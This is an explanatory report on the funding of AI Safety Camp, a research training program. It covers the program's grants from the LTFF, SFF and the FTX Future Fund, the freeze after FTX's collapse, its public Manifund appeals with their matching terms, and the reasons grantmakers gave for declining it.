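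By a simple count of participants, then, hiring a third organiser is a better use of money than paying stipends, even on the most generous assumption. The count leaves out that people may do better work when they worry less about money. It also gives the same weight to a person with no other way into the field as to one who could join several programs, and it depends on the organisers finding a suitable colleague and ten more good projects. These limitations could justify some stipends for people in low-income countries, but they seem unlikely to justify spending $230,000 on stipends before the camp has paid for a third organiser.

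In line with this, the edition 12 budget has no money for stipends, but each project can claim up to $1,000 for tools and computing, the same amount as one team member's stipend. SPAR has a similar policy and has offered computing credits worth several thousand dollars to teams that need them. Such funding helps teams that would otherwise have to pay for their own experiments on AI models, but it doesn't help participants who have to turn down paid work to take part.

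## Who funded the camp, and why did the money run out in 2023?

Before 2023, AI Safety Camp relied mainly on three grantmakers. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported it earliest and most often, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) joined in 2021. The FTX Future Fund gave the most, but FTX went bankrupt within months, and the camp could no longer safely spend what it had received.

### The grants

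| Date | Grantmaker | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | LTFF | $25,000 | Edition 3, near Madrid |
| August 2019 | LTFF | $41,000 | A fourth camp, with a research retreat |
| November 2019 | LTFF | $29,000 | A camp in Toronto |
| April 2021 | LTFF | $85,000 | A virtual and physical camp |
| Second half of 2021 | SFF | $130,000 | General support |
| By July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $290,000 | – |
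| 2023 | LTFF | $72,500 | Stipends |
| By 2023 | SFF | At least $99,000 | Stipends for edition 9 |
| 2025 | SFF | $200,000 | General support, $110,000 of it as a matching pledge |

The LTFF's first four grants come to $180,000, and SFF's 2021 grant brings the total to $310,000. The EA Forum's page on the camp put the total from all three grantmakers at $600,000 by July 2022, which leaves $290,000 for the Future Fund. The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so it gave the camp nearly as much in about five months as the other two had given in three years.

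The $99,000 is what remained of SFF's stipend money when the camp appealed to the public in January 2024, so the original grant may have been larger. The stipend grant was probably separate from the 2021 grant, which was for general support and not tied to stipends.

The LTFF and the camp seem to number the early camps differently. The fund called the Toronto camp the fifth, but it is probably AI Safety Camp's edition 4, which moved online when COVID struck. The organisers may have left the camp funded in August 2019 out of their count, as they were renaming it the "AI Safety Research Program". If so, $41,000 of the LTFF's support went to an event that is not among the eleven editions.

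SFF's money reached the camp through fiscal sponsors, Rethink Charity in 2021 and Ashgro in 2025. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts donations on behalf of a project that is not a registered charity.

The LTFF and SFF were also the main funders of projects that began at the camp. On its Manifund page, AI Safety Camp listed $613,000 in grants to such projects, including $529,000 from these two funders. One project, Modeling Cooperation, started at edition 3 and received $83,000 from SFF in the same round that gave the camp $130,000. In 2025, SFF recommended $328,000 for the AI Standards Lab, which also began at the camp, and a partner organisation, compared with $200,000 for the camp itself. These grants are good evidence that funders valued some of the camp's results, but they did not pay the camp's organisers.

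### Why the LTFF said yes

Oliver Habryka wrote the explanations for all four LTFF grants to the camp from 2019 to 2021, so the fund's published case for funding it is largely his.

His first reasons were that he had heard mostly good things from several past participants and had a positive impression of the organisers, although he did not know any of them well. He liked the camp's emphasis on rigorous reasoning and clear explanations. He also thought people in Europe had too few opportunities to work on AI alignment. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, he judged the cost small compared with the likely impact and was relatively confident that the grant was a good bet.

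He was less sure about results and did not know whether he had seen significant benefits from the earlier camps, though he noted that he had become less connected to the European community. The shortage of opportunities in Europe also increased the risk, because if the camp became the main centre for alignment work there and was not good enough, it could cause the community long-term problems.

Most of his other concerns were about people. He worried about the conflicts at earlier camps and about participants who did not get along with the group. He wanted the organisers to help those participants find another way into the field. Nicole Ross added that exceptionally talented people might meet weaker participants at the camp and form a low opinion of AI safety. Habryka said he would want to engage with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal.

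That conversation did not happen before the next grant. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), he admitted that he had expected at least six months between applications and had not found time for it. He recommended $41,000 anyway, nearly a tenth of everything the fund gave in that round. He felt more uncertain about this grant than about any other he recommended.

He had little evidence about how the previous two camps had gone. He thought they might not be producing much good work, mostly because he expected little from work of this kind in general, but he had no specific evidence against the camp. After approving the grant, he discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about the Human Aligned AI Summer School, a different event with some of the same organisers.

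Habryka's biggest concern was mentoring. Every participant in the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, but he could find no sign that an alignment researcher had commented on any of it. He considered feedback on research directions one of the most important things for newcomers. He was more optimistic because the organisers were planning a workshop where experienced researchers would help choose topics.

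He had many doubts about the camp, but he warned readers in the same report not to take his criticisms as a sign that he disliked the grants. He explained that he often funded a project because it was one of the few of a kind he thought important, provided that it passed a moderate bar for quality. The camp fitted this description well, since it was cheap, some promising people had attended, and Europe had few alternatives. The organisers hoped to host 25 to 30 people, so the grant came to about $1,400 to $1,600 per person, even with a residential retreat.

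Habryka said he would not fund another camp without spending significantly more time investigating it. Less than three months later, he explained a $29,000 grant for the camp in Toronto (Habryka, 2019). He had contacted more past participants, who were mostly quite positive, and had begun to think that programs like this were more important than he had realised. His explanation is only a few sentences long because the fund had little time for write-ups that round, so it is hard to judge how thoroughly he investigated.

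By 2021 he had done more, surveying a subset of past participants and speaking to alumni who had gone on to do promising work, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes. Some reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed substantial harm. Everyone he contacted thought the camp had been, at worst, only slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done.

This is better evidence than he had in 2019, though people who left the field after a disappointing camp were probably less likely to be in his sample. He was still concerned about mentoring, which as far as he could tell had barely improved. He recommended $85,000 anyway because there was enough demand for several such programs, few others existed, and he did not expect a better camp to appear if this one lost its funding. He described the LTFF as the camp's "most central and reliable funder".

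Much of this case depended on the camp having few competitors, and that soon changed. In June 2022, the LTFF gave $316,000 to MATS, then called SERI MATS, for an eight-week program that matched promising researchers with mentors. The grant was larger than the LTFF's five grants to AI Safety Camp combined, and it paid for what Habryka had found missing at the camp. The argument about Europe had also weakened, because an online camp is no more European than any other online program. The organisers could still say that they served people outside the main centres in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

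### How SFF chose the camp

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains how the grants were decided but gives no reasons for individual grants. Each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant. The funders decide how much weight to give each recommender, and software uses the estimates to calculate the grants. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not.

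This suits a program that divides opinion, because one strong supporter may be enough. The camp's 2025 grant is an example. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists results from three groups of recommenders. The three people in the Freedom Track were responsible for the entire $200,000, while the six in the Main Track recommended nothing. One of the three was Zvi Mowshowitz, who had praised the camp in his newsletter in November 2024. SFF did not publish how much each person recommended, so it is unclear whether he was the camp's main supporter.

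Support like this can disappear when the recommenders change. The camp cannot count on finding an enthusiastic recommender in every round, and organisers who need to plan a year ahead would probably prefer a smaller but reliable grant.

The camp's funders were also not fully independent of each other. Habryka was one of SFF's six recommenders in the second half of 2021, a few months after he had recommended the camp to the LTFF. Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the camp's SFF grant, gave $1,417,000 to the LTFF in the same round, so he also funded part of the LTFF's grants. If one or two people changed their minds, it could therefore affect the camp's chances at both funds.

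### From the FTX collapse to an unpaid edition

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The people in charge of a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover some payments the company made before it failed, to help repay its creditors. US law generally allows these clawbacks to go back two years. The Future Fund had been open for less than nine months, so all its grants were recent enough to be at risk.

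A charity might have had to repay its grant even if it had already spent the money, so AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 to cover possible claims. The Future Fund had given it $35,000 more than that, which the organisers had presumably spent. If the grant had come through a fiscal sponsor, as SFF's did, the estate would probably have claimed against the sponsor, which would then have had its own reasons to insist on a freeze.

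In June 2023, the organisers also froze a year's salary for three staff. This may well have been the same money that was frozen for FTX clawbacks, because the amounts are almost identical. At $7,000 a month, the rate in the camp's next budget, three people cost $252,000 a year. However, the camp mentioned the two freezes separately, and it may have paid a different rate in 2023. If they were the same, the camp suffered one loss rather than two, and it had been relying on FTX money to pay its organisers.

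The frozen $255,000 would have covered organisers' salaries for four editions on the lean budget for edition 10, with $31,000 to spare. But if the organisers had spent it and the estate had then demanded it back, they could have owed more than the whole cost of edition 10. The camp had almost no reserves, so it could not safely take that risk, even if it thought a claim unlikely.

The camp's other grants could not fill the gap because they were for participant stipends. The LTFF gave $72,500 for 2023, and SFF gave $99,000 for edition 9. The camp therefore had at least $171,500 for participants in editions 8 and 9, while the people running it had lost their salaries. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen ran edition 9 as volunteers.

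When the camp could no longer pay an organiser, it still had enough money for nearly a hundred team members' stipends. Both stipend grants were restricted, so the organisers could not use this money for salaries.

The camp also asked Open Philanthropy early in 2023 to replace its FTX money, but was turned down. Ellen knew of at least one other organisation training people for the field that had also been turned down. Open Philanthropy did help some individuals who had lost Future Fund support. It reported spending $753,162 on their career transition plans under one program, and listed many of its grants to organisations separately. AI Safety Camp's organisers were not changing careers, although the freeze pushed them towards doing so.

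The organisers do not seem to have said publicly what happened to the $255,000, but the camp does not appear to have recovered all of it. In January 2024 they wrote that they were out of funding, and a year later they were counting on only about $21,000 left over from earlier camps. They may have recovered some of the money in mid-2024, when Ellen reported finding enough for back pay and edition 10 salaries, but donations to the public appeal could also explain that.

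A bankruptcy estate usually has two years from the filing to sue, so FTX's would have had until November 2024 unless the parties agreed to extend the deadline. By now the camp or its sponsor has probably repaid some of the money, reached a settlement, or been able to release it. If the estate never made a claim, the freeze left the organisers working unpaid unnecessarily, though they could not have known this in 2023.

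### A shortage across the field

The camp was looking for new money at a bad time. In *April 2023*, Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF at the time, explained that the fund had raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less funding was available (Bergal, 2023). Applications had meanwhile risen from 35 to 90 a month, and some of the extra applicants would presumably otherwise have gone to the Future Fund.

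The fund was short of people as well as money. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in 2021, had estimated that a typical $20,000 project could take ten hours to evaluate well enough to fund. At that rate, 35 applications a month would take 350 hours, or about two full-time jobs, and 90 would take 900, or more than five. Managers can reject many applications much faster, so the true figures were surely lower. Still, the fund had four permanent managers and five guests, and relied mostly on people who spent less than half their time on grants. Bergal was about to step down as chair, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, expected her to be hard to replace.

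This was bad for an applicant like AI Safety Camp. Habryka had needed a survey and several conversations to become comfortable with the 2021 grant. Since then the camp had moved online and replaced outside experts with project leads, so a manager could not simply rely on his findings. A busy fund is less likely to repeat that work, particularly for a program that needs a new decision every year.

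The LTFF was also competing for donations. Open Philanthropy had offered to match up to $3.5 million given to the fund, and EA Funds announced on December 21, 2023 that donors had filled the match. AI Safety Camp published its "last camp" appeal a few weeks later. Some of the camp's most likely donors had probably just given to the LTFF, perhaps assuming that the fund would support programs like the camp.

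The general shortage explains why the camp had fewer places to apply and faced a higher standard at the LTFF, but it does not fully explain why nobody stepped in. The lean version of edition 10 cost $58,000, less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy had set aside to match donations to the LTFF. Grantmakers still had money for projects they felt strongly about. When a fund raises its standard, it first drops the projects its managers were unsure of, and Habryka had been unsure of the camp more than once. The grantmakers who turned the camp down from 2023 onwards objected to its projects and also had limited time and money.

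### The end of the LTFF

The LTFF has since closed, though not for lack of money this time. Its managers announced the closure on August 11, 2026, and EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the same date for the launch of the LTFF's successor. Since 2017, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. The camp's grants of $25,000 to $85,000 were fairly ordinary in size for the fund.

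In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that he and the other managers had work they considered more valuable. Few others made AI safety grants when the fund began, but several grantmakers now handle large numbers of applications, including for field-building. The legal and reputational constraints of operating within the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds, also frustrated him. Grants to individuals and to work close to politics took a disproportionate amount of time, and he had begun to let this influence what he would consider.

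The fund had about $3.7 million left, more than 19 times the $189,000 that edition 10 of AI Safety Camp cost. Its managers decided to put about $2.8 million towards existing applications and other projects focused on the long-term future, and to give about $0.9 million to the new fund. They planned to distribute much of the $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started. The platform uses the same method as SFF, and the funders in its first round include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The managers expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in that round.

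Lightcone Commons could be useful to the camp because it accepts applications continuously and plans a round about every three months, so the camp would not have to wait a year after a rejection. But the camp would again be applying to people who have known it for years, on a platform run by the man who once recommended it and later thought its project leads had become much weaker. More rounds will help only if some of the evaluators and funders see the camp differently.

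EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. The areas it funds include training for researchers or practitioners and infrastructure for the field. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, so the fund could in principle pay for a low-budget edition of AI Safety Camp.

It is less clear whether the fund would want to support the camp. It gives money to individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations with a new project, but the camp has run since 2018 and mainly needs salaries to continue its existing work. In the launch announcement, EA Funds argued that the field already has many ways to find and develop people and far fewer to start new organisations. The fund began with about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants at the top of its usual range, so it will have to turn down plenty of work within its scope.

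The camp might have a better chance if it proposed something new, such as bringing back the in-person version or giving teams more help to continue after an edition ends. Teams that want to turn their project into an organisation could also apply on their own. They seem closer than the camp to what the fund is looking for, but a grant to one of them would not pay Ellen or Kralisch to organise the next edition.

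## What did the public appeals ask for, and what did they raise?

AI Safety Camp has held three public appeals on Manifund since late 2023, for editions 10, 11 and 12, and donors have given $153,938 to them. That total comes from the transactions listed on Ellen's Manifund profile. The list appears complete, because the donations minus his withdrawals exactly equal his remaining balance of $13,021. Donations averaged about $51,000 per appeal, less than the $58,000 lean budget for edition 10.

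Donors made 65 gifts in all, and the five largest account for two thirds of the money.

### How the minimum works

A pledge on Manifund becomes a donation only if the organiser signs a grant agreement, the pledges reach the minimum by the deadline, and Manifund approves the project. Otherwise Manifund returns the money.

Suppose someone is thinking of pledging $100 to an appeal with a $28,000 minimum. If other people reach the minimum anyway, the $100 adds to the budget like an ordinary donation. If they fall more than $100 short, the donor gets the money back and has lost only the use of it for a few weeks. The pledge affects whether the camp gets any money from the appeal only if the other pledges total between $27,900 and $28,000, which is unlikely.

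The minimum protects small donors but gives them little influence, while someone with more money can have a great deal. When the edition 10 appeal stood at $7,000, a single donor could have secured $28,000 for the camp by giving the other $21,000.

The minimum can also reassure donors who have doubts. One donor, Jason, commented on AI Safety Camp's edition 11 appeal that he was puzzled by others' lack of interest. He made an offer anyway, because it would go through only if other people together offered about 30 times as much. The minimum was $15,000, so he had probably pledged about $500. This is a sensible hedge for one donor, but it works less well if all the donors are relying on each other to have checked the project.

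The camp's minimums were also well below the cost of an edition. The $28,000 minimum for edition 10 was less than half of the lean budget. The $15,000 minimum for edition 11 was not enough for an official edition, which required $40,000. For edition 12, the minimum was $20,000, while basic costs were up to $126,000. A low minimum makes the camp less likely to end up with nothing, but donors could lose their money on an edition that never takes place in full.

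### Edition 10: two more weeks

The organisers published their funding case for edition 10 in December 2023. On January 24, 2024, AI Safety Camp reported in the post "This might be the last AI Safety Camp" that five donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund. The donors would get their money back unless the camp found another $21,000.

Linsefors thought Ellen had chosen the $28,000 minimum in the hope that more money would come through other channels. About $5,500 had come that way by then. When a commenter asked whether alumni could cover the shortfall, an organiser replied that the camp had contacted them and received some donations. A donation of $112 from each of the 251 people in the first eight editions would have met the minimum, though many of them were students or had only recently started work.

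The organisers had to ask Manifund's staff to extend the deadline by two weeks to keep the appeal from being cancelled. The extension probably saved edition 10, but donors who saw the deadline move might take the camp's next one less seriously.

After the appeal succeeded, Ellen first withdrew $48,257, the total of the first 17 gifts. Two of these were for $15,000 each. The appeal would still have passed its minimum with only one of them, but with neither it would have raised $18,257. Further donations brought the total to $68,463.

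The money from the appeal does not account for everything the camp later spent. For the edition 11 appeal, the organisers listed other funding of $65,500 from Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in speculation grants, which SFF offers to applicants who need money before its main round is decided, for a total of $103,000. But Ellen later reported spending $110,000 on salaries for three organisers in edition 10, $76,000 on stipends, $2,000 on teams' expenses and $1,000 on software, or $189,000 in all. The organisers also expected to have at least $21,000 left over from past camps, and they had given themselves some back pay for edition 9.

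The camp therefore needed at least $107,000 from somewhere else. Ellen did not name the source of the back pay and salary money he reported finding in mid-2024, but it cannot all have come from the appeal, because donors had given only about $60,000 on Manifund by then. The best guess is that the camp released some of the $255,000 it had frozen after FTX collapsed. It already held that money, so it would have had no reason to list it as new funding. Some of the stipend money could also have come from older grants.

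### Edition 11: exactly $40,000

The appeal for edition 11 opened in December 2024, with a minimum of $15,000 and a goal of $300,000. By January 21, 2025, it had raised $6,000. The deadline to reach the minimum was February 1. Remmelt Ellen shared the appeal on the EA Forum on January 21 under the title "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'".

The appeal had raised only $7,980, from 17 gifts, when someone gave $12,020. That brought the total to exactly $20,000, which was $5,000 above the minimum. The next gift, of $20,000, brought it to exactly $40,000, the amount the organisers had said they needed to run edition 11 with 25 projects.

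This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Whoever made the second gift was almost certainly paying for the official edition, and may have made the first gift as well. Listing what each amount would buy seems to have persuaded at least one large donor. Donors showed much less interest in the next tier, $70,000 for a third organiser. The total on Manifund later reached $45,115, and one more gift of $70 arrived in 2026.

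Without the two large gifts, the camp might have received nothing. Some of the smaller donors might then have given more, but they would have had to nearly double their pledges to reach even the minimum.

### SFF's award and its conditions

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a much larger award of $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 was a matching pledge. The other $90,000 had no matching condition, but $20,000 of it was a speculation grant the camp had already been awarded, so the new unconditional money was $70,000.

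Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can choose to ask for a matching pledge, which can increase their grant. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the fund first calculates how much each applicant would get without matching. It then estimates how much more good the award would do with outside donations included, and scales up the recommenders' valuations by that proportion. For example, if the outside money raised the value of an award by 40%, SFF would multiply the valuations by 1.4 and recalculate all the grants. The camp may therefore have received a larger total by accepting that more than half of it would be conditional.

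The camp's appeals said that SFF would match every dollar, but there were several conditions:

- The camp had to receive the donation after SFF announced the pledge and by March 31, 2026.
- The donor had to provide contact details so that SFF could check the gift. On Manifund, donors also had to email the organisers a receipt and agree to be contacted.
- The money could not come directly or indirectly from Jaan Tallinn, who was funding the match. A grant from the LTFF might not have counted, because he had given money to that fund.
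- SFF would pay nothing for a quarter in which the camp earned less than $10,000 in matching money. If a hundred people had given $50 each and nobody else had donated that quarter, the camp would have received no match.

SFF also described its pledges as non-binding, though it clearly intended to honour them.

AI Safety Camp explained in its appeal on Every.org that SFF would otherwise hold the matching money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. A $1,000 donation could bring the camp $2,000, but half of that would come at the expense of another project SFF might have funded later. The match was a good reason to donate only for people who thought the camp was a better use of money than whatever SFF would have chosen next.

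In the same appeal, the organisers said SFF's willingness to match so much money showed its confidence in the camp. This somewhat overstated SFF's support, since the whole award came from one of three groups of recommenders and applicants had to request matching themselves.

### The matched appeals

The Every.org drive in autumn 2025 aimed to raise $110,000, the full value of the match. Three donors gave the first $20,000, most of it for stop/pause projects. None had chosen to fund organisers' future salaries, although the camp was shortest on organisers' time.

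Letting donors pick a subject area was a change for the camp. An organiser had earlier worried that letting donors choose between kinds of project could cause conflict within the camp, where people were meant to work together. Most of the money in this drive came from donors who picked a subject area.

The Manifund appeal for edition 12 opened in late January 2026 with a minimum of $20,000 and a deadline of March 6. Ellen set the goal at $90,000, the amount of matching money still available after the Every.org gifts. One donor gave $40,000, and four other gifts totaled $290.

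After the $40,000 gift, the organisers said $50,000 of the match remained. The donations on Every.org and Manifund total $60,290, so the camp had probably qualified for about $60,000 of the $110,000 when the match expired. Neither SFF nor the camp seems to have published the final amount, and gifts through other channels could have increased it. If SFF paid $60,000, the award and the two matched appeals brought in about $210,000. That is more than edition 10 cost in total, but it had to support editions 11 and 12.

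The Manifund appeal itself raised $40,290. Even with full matching, that would come to about $81,000, which is $45,000 less than the $126,000 the organisers had listed as basic costs for edition 12. It was also far below the level at which they had promised to look for another organiser.

The camp might have collected more with different matching terms. Applicants could ask SFF for anything from 25 cents to $4 per dollar raised. At $2 per dollar, the camp would have needed $55,000 in donations to claim the full $110,000, and it raised more than that. SFF gives less extra weight to applicants who ask for a higher rate, so the award might have been smaller, but the Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 per dollar in the same round and was offered up to $270,000. The camp could also have chosen a deadline as late as September 30, 2026, which would have given it six more months to find donors.

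### Who gave to each appeal

| | Edition 10 | Edition 11 | Edition 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | December 2023 | December 2024 | January 2026 |
| Minimum | $28,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Goal or largest budget | $313,000 | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| Gifts under $1,000 | 19 ($1,821) | 19 ($2,165) | 4 ($290) |
| Gifts of $1,000 to $5,000 | 14 ($36,642) | 4 ($11,000) | None |
| Larger gifts | 2 ($30,000) | 2 ($32,020) | 1 ($40,000) |
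| Total on Manifund | $68,463 | $45,185 | $40,290 |

The table covers only Manifund, and some people may have given more than once.

The edition 11 appeal raised less than the edition 10 appeal because the camp lost most of its gifts of $1,000 to $5,000, which had made up more than half of the edition 10 total. By edition 12 there were none. Some of these larger donors may have moved to Every.org, but only three people had given there when the drive had raised $20,000. As many people gave less than $1,000 for edition 11 as for edition 10, and together they gave slightly more.

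This has made the camp more dependent on a few donors. The appeal for edition 10 could have lost either of its two largest donors and still met its minimum. Edition 12 had only one large donor, and the other Manifund donors together gave about enough to pay one organiser for a day.

### What seems to have persuaded people

The edition 11 page has comments from about a dozen former participants, nearly all of them enthusiastic. JJ Hepburn, who took part in edition 3, thought the camp had led him to start working full-time in AI safety at least 18 months sooner. Marcel Mir joined edition 9 soon after a master's degree in law, and his team turned its work on making AI training data more transparent into a submission to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. He was about to start a job in Brussels at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

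Jason cited these comments and the organisers' own account of the camp's impact when he made his offer. Austin Chen, the Manifund co-founder, did not know the organisers or many past participants, so he relied mostly on what he had read. He made a small donation because he believed in rewarding people who had done good work, but what he read did not persuade him to give much more. People who found the camp disappointing are also unlikely to have commented on its fundraising page.

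At least one person who praised the camp later had a role in funding it. Nell Watson wrote on the same page that the camp had supported Watson's projects over several cohorts, and was then one of the three recommenders in the SFF group responsible for the camp's entire 2025 award. SFF did not disclose whether Watson took part in assessing the camp. Watson knew the program better than most grantmakers, which is useful in a recommender, but this connection makes the award weaker as independent evidence of the camp's quality.

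The organisers relied most heavily on Zvi Mowshowitz. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) wrote that if he were going to back "something in this section", he would start with the camp. The organisers replaced those quoted words with "[a talent funnel]", which is fair because the section was about talent funnels. The rest of their quotation is accurate.

However, Mowshowitz began the quoted section by saying he was "widely skeptical" of prioritising talent funnels for AI safety, because he saw many good organisations short of money and no shortage of good people to work for them. He had just served as an SFF recommender and had chosen to give talent development a low priority in that role. He could therefore endorse the camp without recommending a grant to it, and SFF made no main grant to it that year.

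He did rate his confidence in the camp as high, meaning he knew enough to consider it at least a good choice, compared with medium for MATS. He also warned that recommenders had too little time for serious investigation and had to rely on rules of thumb.

His post encouraged readers to donate on Manifund to help pay for stipends. The edition 10 page received about $8,000 between autumn 2024 and early 2025, including one gift of $5,000, so $8,000 is about the most his post could have raised there. It may have done more for the edition 11 appeal, which opened a few weeks later with his praise near the top.

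The organisers dated the quotation November 2024 in some appeals and November 2025 in others. Both dates are correct, because *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) repeated it word for word. Mowshowitz was still sceptical of talent funnels by then, but less so than before. The later date makes the endorsement look more recent than it was, because he does not seem to have looked closely at the camp again. He still listed Linsefors as one of its leaders months after she had stopped organising.

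In both years he rated the camp's funding need as "Low", meaning that less than about $250,000 could probably cover everything it needed. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that a small organisation about to close would get the same label, and that people skimming the list might conclude it didn't need their money. The camp's low costs may therefore have made its need for donations look less urgent.

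### Criticism of how the camp asked

One forum commenter suspected that the $300,000 goal had reduced donations to edition 11. People might think their own gift would make little difference to such a large goal, and they could easily miss that the appeal needed only $15,000 to succeed.

Small donors' gifts give this criticism little support. Editions 10 and 11 received the same number of gifts under $1,000, and edition 12 received only four, even though Ellen had cut the goal to $90,000. The criticism fits donors who gave between $1,000 and $5,000 better, but edition 10 also had a budget of more than $300,000 and attracted 14 such gifts. Since most of the $300,000 was for stipends, the organisers could, without any disadvantage, have set the goal at $70,000 and mentioned stipends separately.

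The same commenter warned that the organisers could not keep announcing that the camp might end. The commenter said donors who rescued it would want to see a plan to make it more financially viable, so that it would not need rescuing again.

The title of the January 2025 post suggests that the organisers were uncomfortable with the warnings too. Ellen addressed the larger problem after the first appeal, writing that the organisers could run editions reliably if people supported the camp reliably. This is true, but it puts the responsibility on donors and would not satisfy someone who wanted a plan for needing less help.

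Linsefors disputed that the second appeal was going worse than the first, saying the camp was "not obviously doing worse" than at the same time a year earlier and that money had been scarce throughout AI safety since FTX collapsed. Ellen thought donations were arriving faster than before. They had some basis for this, since the camp had raised about $6,000 by late January 2025, compared with $7,000 by late January 2024. The difference came later, when the first appeal, for edition 10, attracted many more gifts of a few thousand dollars.

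For edition 12, the organisers dropped the warning and opened their appeal with the match, and the number of gifts fell from 25 to five. Donors may have grown tired of the camp's appeals, as the commenter predicted. They may also have seen that SFF was now supporting the camp and decided that other programs needed the money more. If so, the earlier warnings had worked, and the camp struggled to raise money without an emergency.

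Mowshowitz described this problem in his 2024 post. He argued that donors who ask only what their next dollar will do reward organisations that put their most important work at risk, and punish those that protect that work or spend little. The edition 11 appeal shows how this can happen. Someone paid the exact amount needed to save the edition, but donors covered only about a sixth of the extra $30,000 for a third organiser.

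Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus who supported the camp again in that appeal, said that for two years running the organisers had pointed to glowing reviews, people had hesitated because the usual funders weren't interested, and everyone had argued in the comments. He wondered whether the organisers were "just bad at playing the usual fundraising games". They had admitted something similar in their appeal for edition 10, writing that they had a funding shortage because they had spent little time on networking or on explaining their views to funders.

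## What reasons did grantmakers give for declining?

Oliver Habryka, who assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), is the only grantmaker who has explained in any detail why he turned it down. A manager at Open Philanthropy has named one thing that did not influence its decision, but has not said what did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't publish reasons for individual decisions, so outsiders have only the organisers' summary of its feedback.

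| Grantmaker | Decision | Reason | Who reported the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | No grant, probably for edition 9 | Few exciting projects, and weaker leads than before | Habryka |
| Open Philanthropy | No replacement for FTX money in early 2023 | Its programs did not fit the camp | The organisers, as their own guess |
| Open Philanthropy | No grant, date unclear | Not protests, but nothing else disclosed | The head of its capacity-building team |
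| SFF | $30,000 in speculation grants in 2024, no main grant | About 100 projects competing for scarcer money | The organisers, summarising SFF's feedback |

### What Habryka objected to

Habryka explained his decision in the comments on AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal. He had looked mainly at the camp's listed project leads and the teams that formed around them, and almost none of the leads or their research directions excited him. The camp planned to rely on its leads more than before, so his opinion of them mattered more than it would have in earlier years.

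For a while he considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. The leads seemed to him much worse than in the past, so he didn't feel comfortable predicting the next camp's value from what earlier camps had achieved. He still thought the LTFF had been right to fund the earlier camps.

A grant for a few teams would not have helped the camp much. Its basic cost is mostly salaries, and running three projects instead of 26 would not reduce the organisers' work proportionally. Habryka could have paid stipends for the teams he liked, but the camp already had stipend money.

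Habryka had given the organisers a shorter answer earlier. In its funding case for edition 10, AI Safety Camp reported that its evaluator for both SFF and the LTFF in the previous round was too busy, and that he guessed he was "not currently super interested" in most of the projects or in the area for restricting AI development. When a reader asked which funders had declined and why, Ellen named Habryka as the main evaluator at both funds.

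Donors should therefore not count the LTFF and SFF as two independent judgments from that period. Someone in the January 2024 discussion who had also decided against the camp, most likely Habryka, wrote that he learns only a little from whether a project gets funding, because there are so few funders. Other people seem to read more into it. The former participant who had raised money for AI safety groups in Hungary had met dozens of people at conferences who thought the camp was great but became somewhat less confident in it because nobody was funding it.

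Habryka did not mention a shortage of money, but it probably affected what counted as good enough. A handful of exciting projects might have been enough for a grant in 2021 but not in 2023. Bergal estimated that 28% of the grants the LTFF had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the standard it adopted at the end of that year. The fund had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that did pass. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund accepted 19.3% of applications over those eleven months, down from 37.4% in the sixteen months before. In the comments on AI Safety Camp's edition 11 appeal, Linsefors pointed out that Habryka had stopped supporting the camp just as funding for the whole field fell.

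### Which edition did he refuse?

Habryka wasn't sure which edition he had assessed, but thought it was the virtual camp in 2023, which would be edition 8. The LTFF paid $72,500 for stipends that year, so it cannot have refused that camp altogether.

Edition 9 fits better. The organisers recruited its leads in 2023, but the teams started work in January 2024, so Habryka may have been remembering the year he looked at the plans. The organisers' list of funding for edition 9 included SFF's stipend grant and nothing from the LTFF. In his earlier reply, Habryka also referred to the "do not build uncontrollable AI" area, the camp's name for its stop/pause projects in that edition.

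Alternatively, he may have studied edition 8 closely but been too busy to do the same for edition 9, so he gave the organisers only a guess. In that case, another LTFF manager could have approved the 2023 stipends despite his objections, or the fund could have refused a larger request and paid only for stipends. Neither side seems to have published the application.

How much weight to give Habryka's opinion of the leads depends on which edition he was looking at. Edition 8 had 14 projects, and edition 9 had nearly twice as many. Two unpaid organisers chose the edition 9 projects after what they admitted was a quick assessment. If Habryka was looking at edition 9, he saw the camp when its organisers had the least time to improve proposals, and the funding crisis may have caused some of the decline he noticed. If he was looking at edition 8, the projects included the one that became AI Standards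 Lab, which several grantmakers later supported.

### Open Philanthropy

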